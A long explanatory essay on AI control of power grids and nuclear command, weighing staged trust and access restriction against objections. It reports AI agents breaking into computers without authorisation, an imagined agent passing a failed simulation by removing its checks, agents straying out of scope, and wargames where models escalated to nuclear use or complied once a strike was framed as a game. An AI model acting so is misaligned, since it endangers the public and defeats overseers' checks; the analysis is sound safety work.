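# Giving advanced AI systems control over critical infrastructure and weapons: the case for staged trust and access restriction

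## What does it mean to give an AI system control?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water and communications, whose failure would endanger many people. Engineers have automated parts of it for decades, and armed forces have done the same with air and missile defence. AI companies now offer systems that can do a wider range of work. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. Utilities, armed forces and governments have to decide how much of their work to let these systems take over where one bad action could kill many people.

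The cautious position combines access restriction and staged trust. Access restriction means giving an AI system less reach and fewer powers than its owner technically could. Staged trust means extending those powers step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. Others would bring AI into grids and armed forces more readily, under conditions that vary with the task, and some would do it as fast as they can because they think delay has serious drawbacks too. These positions are hard to compare while the word "control" stays vague. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand and one that opens circuit breakers are both "AI in the grid", but they require very different amounts of trust.

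### Four roles

An AI system can inform people, recommend an action to them, act after a person approves, or act alone. The table shows each role in two invented situations: a transmission line close to overload and a missile heading towards a warship.

| Role | Power grid | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The system forecasts that the line will overload within half an hour. | The system marks one radar track as a probable missile. |
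| Recommending | It proposes which power plants should raise or cut their output. The operator gives the orders. | It proposes an interceptor for the missile. The crew aim and fire. |
| Acting after approval | It prepares the orders and sends them to the plants when the operator accepts. | It aims the interceptor and launches when an officer consents. |
| Acting alone | It sends the orders by itself. | It detects, aims and fires by itself. |

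Access and authority grow at different steps down the table. Access is the set of systems and channels that an AI system can technically reach. It grows between recommending and acting after approval, because acting requires a working connection to the power plants or the launcher. Authority is the set of actions that the system may take without further approval. It grows only at the last step, from acting after approval to acting alone. This step can leave access unchanged, and the owner can often make it by changing a setting.

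A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons of the second kind, as well as weapons that nobody supervises. How useful an overseer on the loop is depends on how much time they have to react. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in 2025 that AI is helping to create a power grid that runs by the second, much faster than human operators can respond. At that pace, an overseer may be able to stop later wrong actions but not the first. If everything that matters happens before anyone could react, the overseer has no real control.

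An AI system that only informs or recommends can still be dangerous, even though it has no authority in either role. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias, and a forecast that everybody believes can settle a decision before anyone formally makes it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them, because the AI was used in an intelligence or surveillance system outside nuclear command and control.

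### One model in two places

A system's role alone does not determine how dangerous it is. Software that controls an office block's heating on its own can do less harm than software that only advises a commander. The danger also depends on what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "deployment environment" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. The term covers how people use an AI system and its technical and institutional surroundings. They single out three features. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI system interacts with, and is high for energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. Access is the set of resources and channels through which the AI system can affect the world. Permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code or moving money, and correspond closely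 to authority.

The three features come from an analysis of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control, but they apply equally well to ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues compare a customer service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud infrastructure. The system with cloud access could create new computing resources for itself or copy a model's internal parameters to another machine, which the chatbot has no opportunity to do.

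Suppose a utility uses a model to draft replies to customers, and a clerk reads each reply before it goes out. If the model fabricates a fact and the clerk misses it, the company has to apologize. If the utility also lets the model log in to the control room and send switching commands, the same tendency to fabricate can cut power to a hospital. Testing the model by itself could not distinguish the two cases, because the model is identical in both.

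An AI system can have more access than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues count personalised conversations with people as a channel, so a chatbot with no connection to machinery can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. Access also often exceeds authority. If the utility's login permits both reading and switching, and an engineer instructs the model only to read, only that instruction stops the model from opening the breakers. The model may follow it, but a read-only login would prevent switching even if the model didn't.

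### Operational technology

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The definition includes industrial control systems, transport systems and the electronic locks on a building. Office computing handles records, and a person can usually restore a damaged record from a copy, but a wrong command to a pump or breaker has already moved something by the time anybody notices.

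Engineers commonly describe operational technology in levels, from sensors and motors at the bottom, through local controllers and supervisory systems, up to the business network. In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC, and agencies from five other countries mapped AI onto these levels in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Predictive models are typically used at the operational levels to spot equipment anomalies or estimate when a part will fail, while language models are typically used at the business levels, sometimes with data from the plant.

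The agencies give separate advice on access and authority. On access, they prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system never has a standing connection into the plant. On authority, they tell owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they warn that where AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

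### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and equipment that warn of attack and carry a leader's orders to nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them, which includes training and maintenance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, including warning radars, infrared satellites that detect missile launches, hardened communications satellites and flying command posts. Together, these systems must meet what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement, meaning that a presidential order must always get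 through, whatever the damage, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

The authority to command nuclear weapons differs from the equipment that carries the commands. In the United States, the president holds this authority, and specialists call its exercise nuclear command and control (NC2). Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the apparatus that makes the authority effective. Shanahan calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. The difference matters for any promise about AI, because a president could keep full authority while AI systems sorted the satellite data, drafted the options and routed the messages. A pledge that a human will decide would still allow AI to do all of this between a first warning and a launch order, a period that can last from minutes to weeks.

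### Narrow software and general-purpose models

Weapons and critical infrastructure have used automation for decades. In the late 1950s, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled North America's anti-aircraft missiles and fighter-interceptors, according to Cortino and Murphy. Factories and power stations still run on "ladder logic", in which an engineer writes out every rule, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a set value. Critical infrastructure has also long used machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC.

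Narrow software of this sort can fail badly. A learned model can also drift, losing accuracy as the plant changes and new data stop resembling its training data. But a model that predicts bearing failures turns a few sensor readings into a number, so an engineer can write down what it is for, limit its output, and check it against that description.

General-purpose models do not fit the procedure. Most frontier models are built around a large language model, which can accept and produce almost any text, and an agent then turns that text into commands. The possible outputs are too numerous to list and check, and the system's behavior depends on what it reads while working, including text planted by an attacker. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. A language model can also state an invented instrument reading as fluently as a real one.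 CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions, but that judgment may not hold for later models. He also expects it to be far harder to enforce what an advanced agent must not do than to direct it towards a particular task, and this looks more likely to stay true. Better models do not obviously help, since a more capable agent has more ways of reaching its goal and somebody has to foresee the unacceptable ones. This flexibility is also the attraction, because unlike a ladder-logic controller, a general-purpose model might be useful in situations its engineers never imagined.

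### Where AI works today

In the electricity sector, most documented uses of AI inform people or recommend actions. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) adds bidding into power markets, wildfire detection and "plant operations", a term too vague to assign to any one role. Some AI systems at the edge of the grid act on their own. RAND describes systems that automatically adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, and others that shift consumption to cheaper hours.

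Plans for AI in grid operations go further than current practice. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported in July that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, but funding a tool does not show that any control room relies on it. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning, according to Walton (2026) in *Machine Learning Curves*. That work concerns how to connect new plants and customers and involves no live switching. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, has gathered more than 25 organisations to develop a common risk assessment for AI in grid operations, including levels of autonomy, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

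One mundane obstacle to giving AI systems more control is a lack of records. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Staged trust depends on that record, because without it a year of smooth operation is little evidence that the system is ready for the next stage.

Armed forces have gone further in using AI for planning and intelligence than for anything nuclear. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They said nuclear uses were a lower priority, though work continued on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Guarding a network against intruders is very different from interpreting a missile warning, but it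 still puts AI inside the nuclear command system.

In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications or into formal nuclear decision-making, but he thought it was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, had already said that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions while keeping a human in the loop. Shanahan's finding is compatible with that statement only if "directly" excludes using AI to inform decisions and recommend actions, the roles it is most likely to take first.

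Based on this public evidence, a frontier model with authority over a whole transmission grid or a nuclear launch is speculative. The evidence is better for grids than for nuclear forces, where secrecy would hide much of what an outsider would want to check.

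## Why restrict AI in grids and weapons, and what does restriction cost?

No frontier model appears to run a grid or a nuclear force yet, so for now restriction mostly means not giving AI more control. The lost benefits, such as cheaper electricity or fewer blackouts because a faster system prevents them, are easy to overlook because they never occur. Whether restriction is worth losing them depends on an argument with five premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

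### The argument for restriction

Losses from grid failures or the use of weapons can be very large, and some are permanent. A long winter blackout stops heating and water pumps, and eventually shuts down hospitals whose generators run out of fuel. The utility can reconnect its customers, but it may need more than a year to replace a large transformer, and it cannot undo the deaths the blackout caused. A nuclear exchange could kill many millions.

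Events can also happen too fast for people to correct mistakes. When a transmission line disconnects, its load moves immediately to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect too. A wrong command at the start of such a cascade can cause damage before an operator has finished reading the alarm. Leaders warned of a missile attack may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

Few companies build frontier models, so utilities that adopt one will often use the same model as their neighbours, with the same flaws.

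Nobody can yet verify what a frontier model will do in new conditions. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that inspecting a model's internals does not help much. A person can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, but nobody can translate the vast number of parameters in an advanced learned model into understandable rules. Developers must therefore rely on testing, which covers only the conditions somebody thought to test. Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational computer of the US nuclear command system. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, because a realistic training tape contains the sensor data of a real one and the evidence of the mistake lay outside that data. A system with more information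 might do better, but only if its designers had foreseen what it would need to know.

Only the premise about verification concerns the AI itself. Size, permanence and speed are properties of the grid or the weapon, and would be just as worrying with an exhausted engineer in charge. The premise about shared models concerns the market. Even if researchers learned to verify frontier models, a blackout would be just as large. A country can also make the same warning software less dangerous by changing its weapons. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which puts pressure on a leader to launch them on warning, before the attacking warheads land. Lin points out that a false warning would be less dangerous for a country without such missiles, though he takes no position on whether to give them up.

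DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues on similar grounds in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the trust a system needs should grow with what it can change and how hard the change is to undo.

These premises establish that a failure could be terrible, but not that a disaster is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study, argues that an initial failure, its spread and the breakdown of safeguards each need their own evidence.

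### A break-even condition

Someone who accepts all five premises still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, since zero is not on offer with human operators either. Let b be the yearly benefit of delegating a task to an AI system, L the loss in a disaster, and Δp the amount by which delegation raises the yearly chance of that disaster. Delegation pays only if

b > Δp × L, which is the same as Δp < b / L.

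Suppose delegation saves a utility $50 million a year and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The savings exceed the expected loss only if delegation raises the annual probability of disaster (Δp) by less than 50 million divided by 100 billion, or 1 in 2,000. One year without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the system meets this standard.

This formula is easy to misapply because Δp is the risk under the AI system minus the risk under human operators. If the grid already has a 1-in-500 yearly chance of disaster under human operators, the AI system reaches the limit when it raises that chance to 1 in 400. If it lowers the chance, Δp is negative and delegation passes the test even with no other benefit.

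The benefit b is also a difference, and enthusiasts tend to overstate it. In a Fortune (2025) commentary, the energy head of Amazon Web Services promises rapid improvements in grid stability "in months, not decades". Amazon sells such tools, so the promise deserves some skepticism. But the tools in the commentary simulate future conditions and recommend fixes to people, which restriction can allow. Suppose advice alone delivers $45 million of the $50 million. Letting the tools act alone is then worth only $5 million more, and the risk it adds must stay below 1 in 20,000.

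The formula also leaves out several things that matter, beginning with risk aversion. It treats a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $50 million. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, which is why they buy insurance for more than their expected losses. A country could also recover more easily from a hundred separate $1 billion accidents than from one $100 billion accident. For both reasons, the acceptable Δp is below 1 in 2,000.

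The utility has an incentive to accept more risk than society should. A company worth $20 billion cannot lose $100 billion, because it would go bankrupt first and its customers would bear the rest of the loss. With L capped at $20 billion, the company would accept a risk of up to 1 in 400, five times what is acceptable for society as a whole. This is a reason for someone other than the utility to set the limit.

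L also excludes deaths unless someone assigns them a dollar value. If the disaster killed 10,000 people and each death counted as $10 million, L would double to $200 billion and the acceptable risk would halve to 1 in 4,000. Some people reject putting any dollar value on deaths, especially when the people at risk don't receive the savings.

There is no sensible figure for L in a nuclear war. As L grows, the acceptable increase in risk, Δp, shrinks towards zero, but any reduction in risk becomes more valuable. A very large L therefore doesn't rule out all uses of AI around nuclear weapons. If an AI system slightly reduced the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, the same arithmetic would make it reckless to refuse it. Lin suggests some candidates. AI could continuously screen information about the people who handle nuclear weapons and flag concerns for human review, or help confirm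 the identity of someone who asks for physical access. The disagreement is over the sign and size of Δp for each use, and knowing that L is very large doesn't settle it.

Finally, the formula compares only delegating now and never delegating, but the utility could also wait for evidence. Suppose it thinks the AI system is equally likely to add no risk or a yearly risk of 1 in 1,250. The average added risk is 1 in 2,500, which passes the formula's test, and delegation is worth $10 million a year on average ($50 million in benefits minus $40 million in expected losses). Now suppose a year in shadow mode, in which the system runs on live data but nobody carries out its decisions, would reveal which case is true. A utility that waits earns nothing in the first year and afterwards delegates only if the system is safe, which is worth $25 million a year on average. Over ten years, delegating at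 once and sticking with it yields an average of $100 million, while waiting yields $225 million.

This example overstates the value of waiting. A utility that delegated at once, learned just as much and then withdrew if necessary would do slightly better, at $235 million. So waiting is most valuable where withdrawal is hard, for instance because the experienced operators have left. It has no value if nobody runs the trial, and no real trial would give such a clear answer. Models also keep changing, so a utility could spend a year gathering evidence about a model that its supplier then replaces. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can evaluate and control, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control.

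### Ten operators with one model

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that ten neighbouring utilities rather than one let AI systems balance their networks. A storm unlike any the systems have encountered hits all ten, and each system has a 1% chance of issuing a disastrous command. The region can cope if two utilities fail, but not if three do.

If the systems fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in the storm is about 1 in 8,800. If all ten utilities use the same model, and the only danger is that the storm exposes a flaw in it, either all the systems fail or none does, and the chance of regional collapse is 1 in 100. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent systems fail together.

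Each system's failure rate is 1% in both cases, so a regulator who examined the utilities one at a time would see no difference. Sharing a model lowers the chance that at least one utility fails from nearly 10% to 1%, but any failure then hits all of them at once. That is a bad trade when neighbours depend on each other for emergency power.

Real utilities would fall somewhere in between. They own different equipment and feed their systems different data, and random variation might lead two copies of a model to respond differently to the same storm. But even a small proportion of shared failures makes a joint failure much more likely. If only a tenth of each system's failures came from a common flaw, the chance of all ten failing together would be about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 100 billion billion for independent systems. Sienicki and Sienicki also expect shared models, infrastructure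 and decision pipelines to make failures correlated, but they do not measure how strongly. Such a measurement would make the case for this premise much stronger.

A shared model can also become unavailable to all its users at once. DeBardeleben recounts that when the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in 2026, the company briefly suspended both models for all customers because it could not verify nationality in real time. Utilities that depended on the models would all have lost them at the same time.

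Each utility could therefore meet its own break-even condition while the region still failed. Using different models would help, as would keeping staff and conventional software that can run the network without AI. A second copy of the same model is a poor backup, and a poor reviewer of the first copy's decisions, because it can fail in the same way.

### Humans also err

Defenders of restriction can seem to compare AI with a perfect operator, when the real alternative is a tired person on a night shift. People misread displays, skip steps and panic. If an AI system would cause fewer disasters than the people it replaced, each year of caution would lead to avoidable deaths, and it would be perverse to demand proof of safety that no human operator could give. DeBardeleben, who argues for tight controls on AI agents, concedes that humans fail constantly and that many AI systems will outperform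 many humans on many tasks.

DeBardeleben replies that institutions rely on accountability to cope with human failure. A person who knowingly takes a dangerous shortcut knows beforehand that they risk their job or even prison, but an AI system has no career to lose. He imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that showed something was wrong with the physics. A scientist tempted to do this would know that they might be held responsible later. Engineers can retrain or shut down the agent afterwards, but this puts no pressure on the agent when it chooses. He calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry" and concludes that the process that proposes an action should not also be its sole approver and auditor.

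This reply applies better to deliberate shortcuts than to honest mistakes, because fear of dismissal does not keep a tired operator alert. Society holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible for an autopilot, rather than the autopilot itself, and DeBardeleben agrees that the same should apply to AI. He adds that the organisation's liability has to lead it to put preventive controls in place before the system acts, because otherwise liability mostly matters after the accident.

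For honest mistakes, we should compare human and AI error rates on the same task, including the rare days when things go badly wrong. Copies of a model may all make the same mistake, whereas different human crews will usually make different ones. If the AI system still does better, the objection succeeds for that task and the restriction should be lifted.

### Some tasks are too fast for people

Grid protection has to cut off a short circuit in a fraction of a second, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. If a person has to approve every such action, many responses will come too late. People may also press "accept" automatically because they have no time to do anything else, in which case the restriction would give up the defence without adding any human control.

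All of this is true, but it is an argument for automation in general. Protective relays already disconnect faulty lines without human approval, using narrow software or hardware that engineers can test against a short specification. A frontier model that writes out its reasoning may need longer than the emergency lasts. The objection is stronger when a task is both fast and too complicated for simple rules, such as rebalancing a region after several power plants fail together. Engineers could let an AI system act there within an operating envelope, a fixed range of conditions and permitted actions, with conventional software to block everything else. This limits the damage the system can do, but it also blocks unusual actions that an emergency might require, which is a real drawback of restriction in these cases.

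Some of the time pressure also results from choices. Lin considers it less risky to use AI to select targets in advance than in real time, because advance selection lets planners check the results before anyone acts on them. The pressure to launch on warning comes partly from the decision to keep missiles where an enemy can destroy them.

### Rivals will not wait

If one country keeps AI out of its forces while a rival adopts it throughout its own, the rival may plan faster and see more. Lin describes a particularly serious possibility, in which AI and advanced sensors help a country find enemy missile submarines. These submarines discourage a first strike because they can hide and hit back, so a rival that could locate them might be more tempted to strike first.

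The cautious country also cannot simply agree with its rival that both will hold back, because compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarine construction, but not work on AI, which takes place indoors. Lin thinks that even inspectors with access to a computer would learn little, because a determined owner could disguise the purpose of its code. He concludes that nations should not rely on mutual agreements to give up AI in their nuclear forces.

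He still recommends self-restraint, because the dangers from a rival's AI and from one's own have different remedies. A country whose submarines have become easier to find can make them quieter or change their routes. Letting its own model interpret missile warnings would not hide the submarines, and a false alarm from that model would endanger the country whatever its rival had done. Competition is therefore a reason to adopt AI for particular military tasks where it gives an advantage, but a poor reason to adopt it everywhere. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might still disagree with him about automated retaliation.

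The objection is still fairly strong for conventional war, since a side that requires approval for each shot may lose to one that does not. It is very weak for civilian grids, because a country gains no military lead by letting AI open circuit breakers a year earlier, and b already includes the value of cheaper electricity.

### Defenders need capable AI inside their networks

Keeping AI out of a utility's network doesn't stop attackers from using AI against it. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that AI can find and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover and recover from an attack. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, describes a limited window for strengthening defences before AI-enabled attacks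 become far more widespread. If this is right, a utility that keeps AI out to prevent a blackout may suffer one from an attack while it waits for better evidence about AI.

There is some evidence that AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Dragos, an industrial security company, put a frontier model on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model distinguished the operational technology from the ordinary computers, then found two unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays. The flaws exposed the logic that determines when breakers trip.

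OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agencies used frontier models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws the models found and confirmed 95% as genuine. This result is useful because security staff have limited time for false alarms, but it does not show how many flaws the models missed.

OpenAI made this case to US utilities in 2026. Its discussions with power companies about grid security began on 20 July (Mak, 2026, *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*), and that month it hosted the security chiefs of a dozen major utilities in San Francisco. *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (Axios, 2026) cites as background a wave of apparently AI-assisted attacks on US water systems and an incident in which OpenAI's own models had broken into another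 company.

On 3 September OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its programme of AI tools for cyber defence, along with training and technical support. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists grid operators and water systems among the priorities and sets a target for recipients to use the subsidy within six months. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia attended a meeting that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pitched Daybreak in person to executives at a meeting of the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association. Mak reports that Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Co. and NextEra Energy were there.

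These figures describe OpenAI's offer more than its use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that OpenAI's claim about utilities serving more than half the US population counts those that came to a meeting. Regulators may also limit how much technology spending utilities can recover from customers. Many operators lack staff who understand both cybersecurity and physical equipment, and access to models is unlikely to solve that problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

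Most of what OpenAI offers is compatible with restriction. It lists reviewing old code, analysing suspicious activity, finding and ranking vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes, none of which requires control of a circuit breaker. A utility can run the model on copies of its software in a laboratory and have its own staff install the fixes. Poland's cyber response team worked in a similar way when OpenAI's models helped it find six flaws in widely used router software. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings, and the manufacturer released the fixes. Simonovich also wants AI in defence, along with dividing networks into segments and applying "least privilege", which means giving each account only the permissions its job requires.

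The reply is weaker for an attack in progress. If an intruder needs only 15 minutes and a small water utility has nobody on duty at three in the morning, an AI system that can only send an alert may be useless. One compromise is to let it take steps that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting an office laptop. Disconnecting a control room from its substations is riskier, because an attacker could fake an intrusion to trick the defensive system into doing the sabotage. The defending agent also has to stay within the systems its owner assigned to it. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions and every time with them. These results are less reassuring for an agent that runs thousands of times a year than for a single session.

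### Limits on autonomy and limits on access

These objections involve two kinds of limit. Limits on autonomy reduce an AI system's authority, usually by requiring a person's approval. Limits on access remove the connections through which it could act or read data. The table compares an approval rule with removing every connection to the equipment.

| What goes wrong | A person must approve each action | The system has no connection to the equipment |
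|---|---|---|
| The system proposes a wrong switching command. | Helps if the person notices the mistake. | Stops the system from sending it. |
| The system ignores its instructions and tries to act by itself. | Fails if the rule is only an instruction. | Stops it. |
| An operator believes wrong advice. | Fails, because the operator approves. | Fails, because the operator carries out the advice. |
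| An employee uses the system to plan sabotage. | Fails, because the employee does the rest. | Fails, though withholding plant data makes it harder. |

Limits on access protect against the system itself more reliably than limits on autonomy, because they don't depend on a reviewer paying attention or on the model following instructions. They also reduce the system's usefulness more, because they block useful actions along with harmful ones. Neither kind of limit does much to prevent human misuse, which Sienicki and Sienicki point out can cause severe harm even through systems with little autonomy.

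Companies also limit who may use a model. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). Such limits can hurt defenders too. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA), citing other outlets, reports that some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Daybreak's basic tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly downloadable models without safeguards.

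Bad advice is most dangerous in nuclear command. Lin imagines a chain in which AI systems handle everything from the sensor data to a confident recommendation. The leader would then have no other information with which to judge the recommendation. Keeping AI out of nuclear command would not remove every danger. In another scenario Lin imagines, an AI system has authority to attack satellites with conventional weapons. If the satellites also supported the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might see the attack as a strategic threat.

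Because neither limit stops bad advice, the choice of task matters a great deal. Lin offers six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already pursue something similar commercially.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check it against a clear truth.
- Everything else keeps working if the AI fails.
- There is an independent way to contain the worst outcomes.

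He thinks a use makes more sense the more of these it meets, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things. Predicting which missile parts will wear out can meet most of them, since technicians can inspect the part and a wrong guess usually wastes only some money. Judging whether an enemy intends to attack meets almost none of them.

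## How have AI systems behaved when they could act?

Researchers have tested language models on something close to judging an enemy's intentions, a task that fits Lin's conditions poorly. They put a model in charge of an invented country, or have it advise a leader, and record what it chooses. Because a wrong choice hurts nobody, these experiments are possible to run but hard to interpret. Evidence from outside simulations came in 2026, when AI agents entered the computers of companies and governments without authorisation. These intrusions had real victims, but none of the agents was running a power grid or a weapon.

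### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early example of the method, Rivera and colleagues let several models govern invented nations in a wargame. Few wargames had looked specifically at language models, according to a policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, writing that most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

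Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both players committed to their moves before seeing the other's.

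The models could choose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were being considered to destroying the enemy's capital and cities. The table shows how far each model escalated in its 14 games, counting its game against itself twice.

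| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice without choosing it, because the game simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and several tactical strikes in the other. Claude never chose all-out war, but 14 games are too few to be strong evidence of restraint. If Claude had a 19% chance of choosing it in each game, it would still avoid doing so in all 14 about one time in 20.

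Payne also reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games, but a game could apparently count towards that figure without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. He counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats: one targets cities and demands surrender, and the other prepares a final strike. King's College London, Payne's university, describes the 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

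The 95% is also a rate per game, and each game gave the players many chances to cross the threshold. They made about 650 choices in all. Payne counts 28 choices at or above the threshold that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also crossed it on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11% of choices.

None of the models ever chose a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Payne concludes that the models did treat the line between tactical strikes and all-out war as special, but that human strategists usually put such a line much lower.

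GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. Still, someone who saw only the games without deadlines could easily have judged GPT-5.2 to be cautious.

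### How much depends on the game

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. Conceding would usually have meant losing territory, which may be why no model did it. Threats against cities earned little until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The game subtracted lost forces, but the scoring Payne describes did not count civilian deaths. The models did not see the numerical value of each action, though they could see territory change each turn.

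The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the prompt included a warning that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini's choice was partly a result of accepting that warning. But the prompt did not dictate the outcome, because Claude doubted the intelligence in the same scenario and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions.

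Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a game with one decision. Nine models each advised a country on whether to launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that had none and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win. In one version, the country was already far ahead and would have won anyway. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still recommended launching in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but took part once he described the decision as a move in an academic game.

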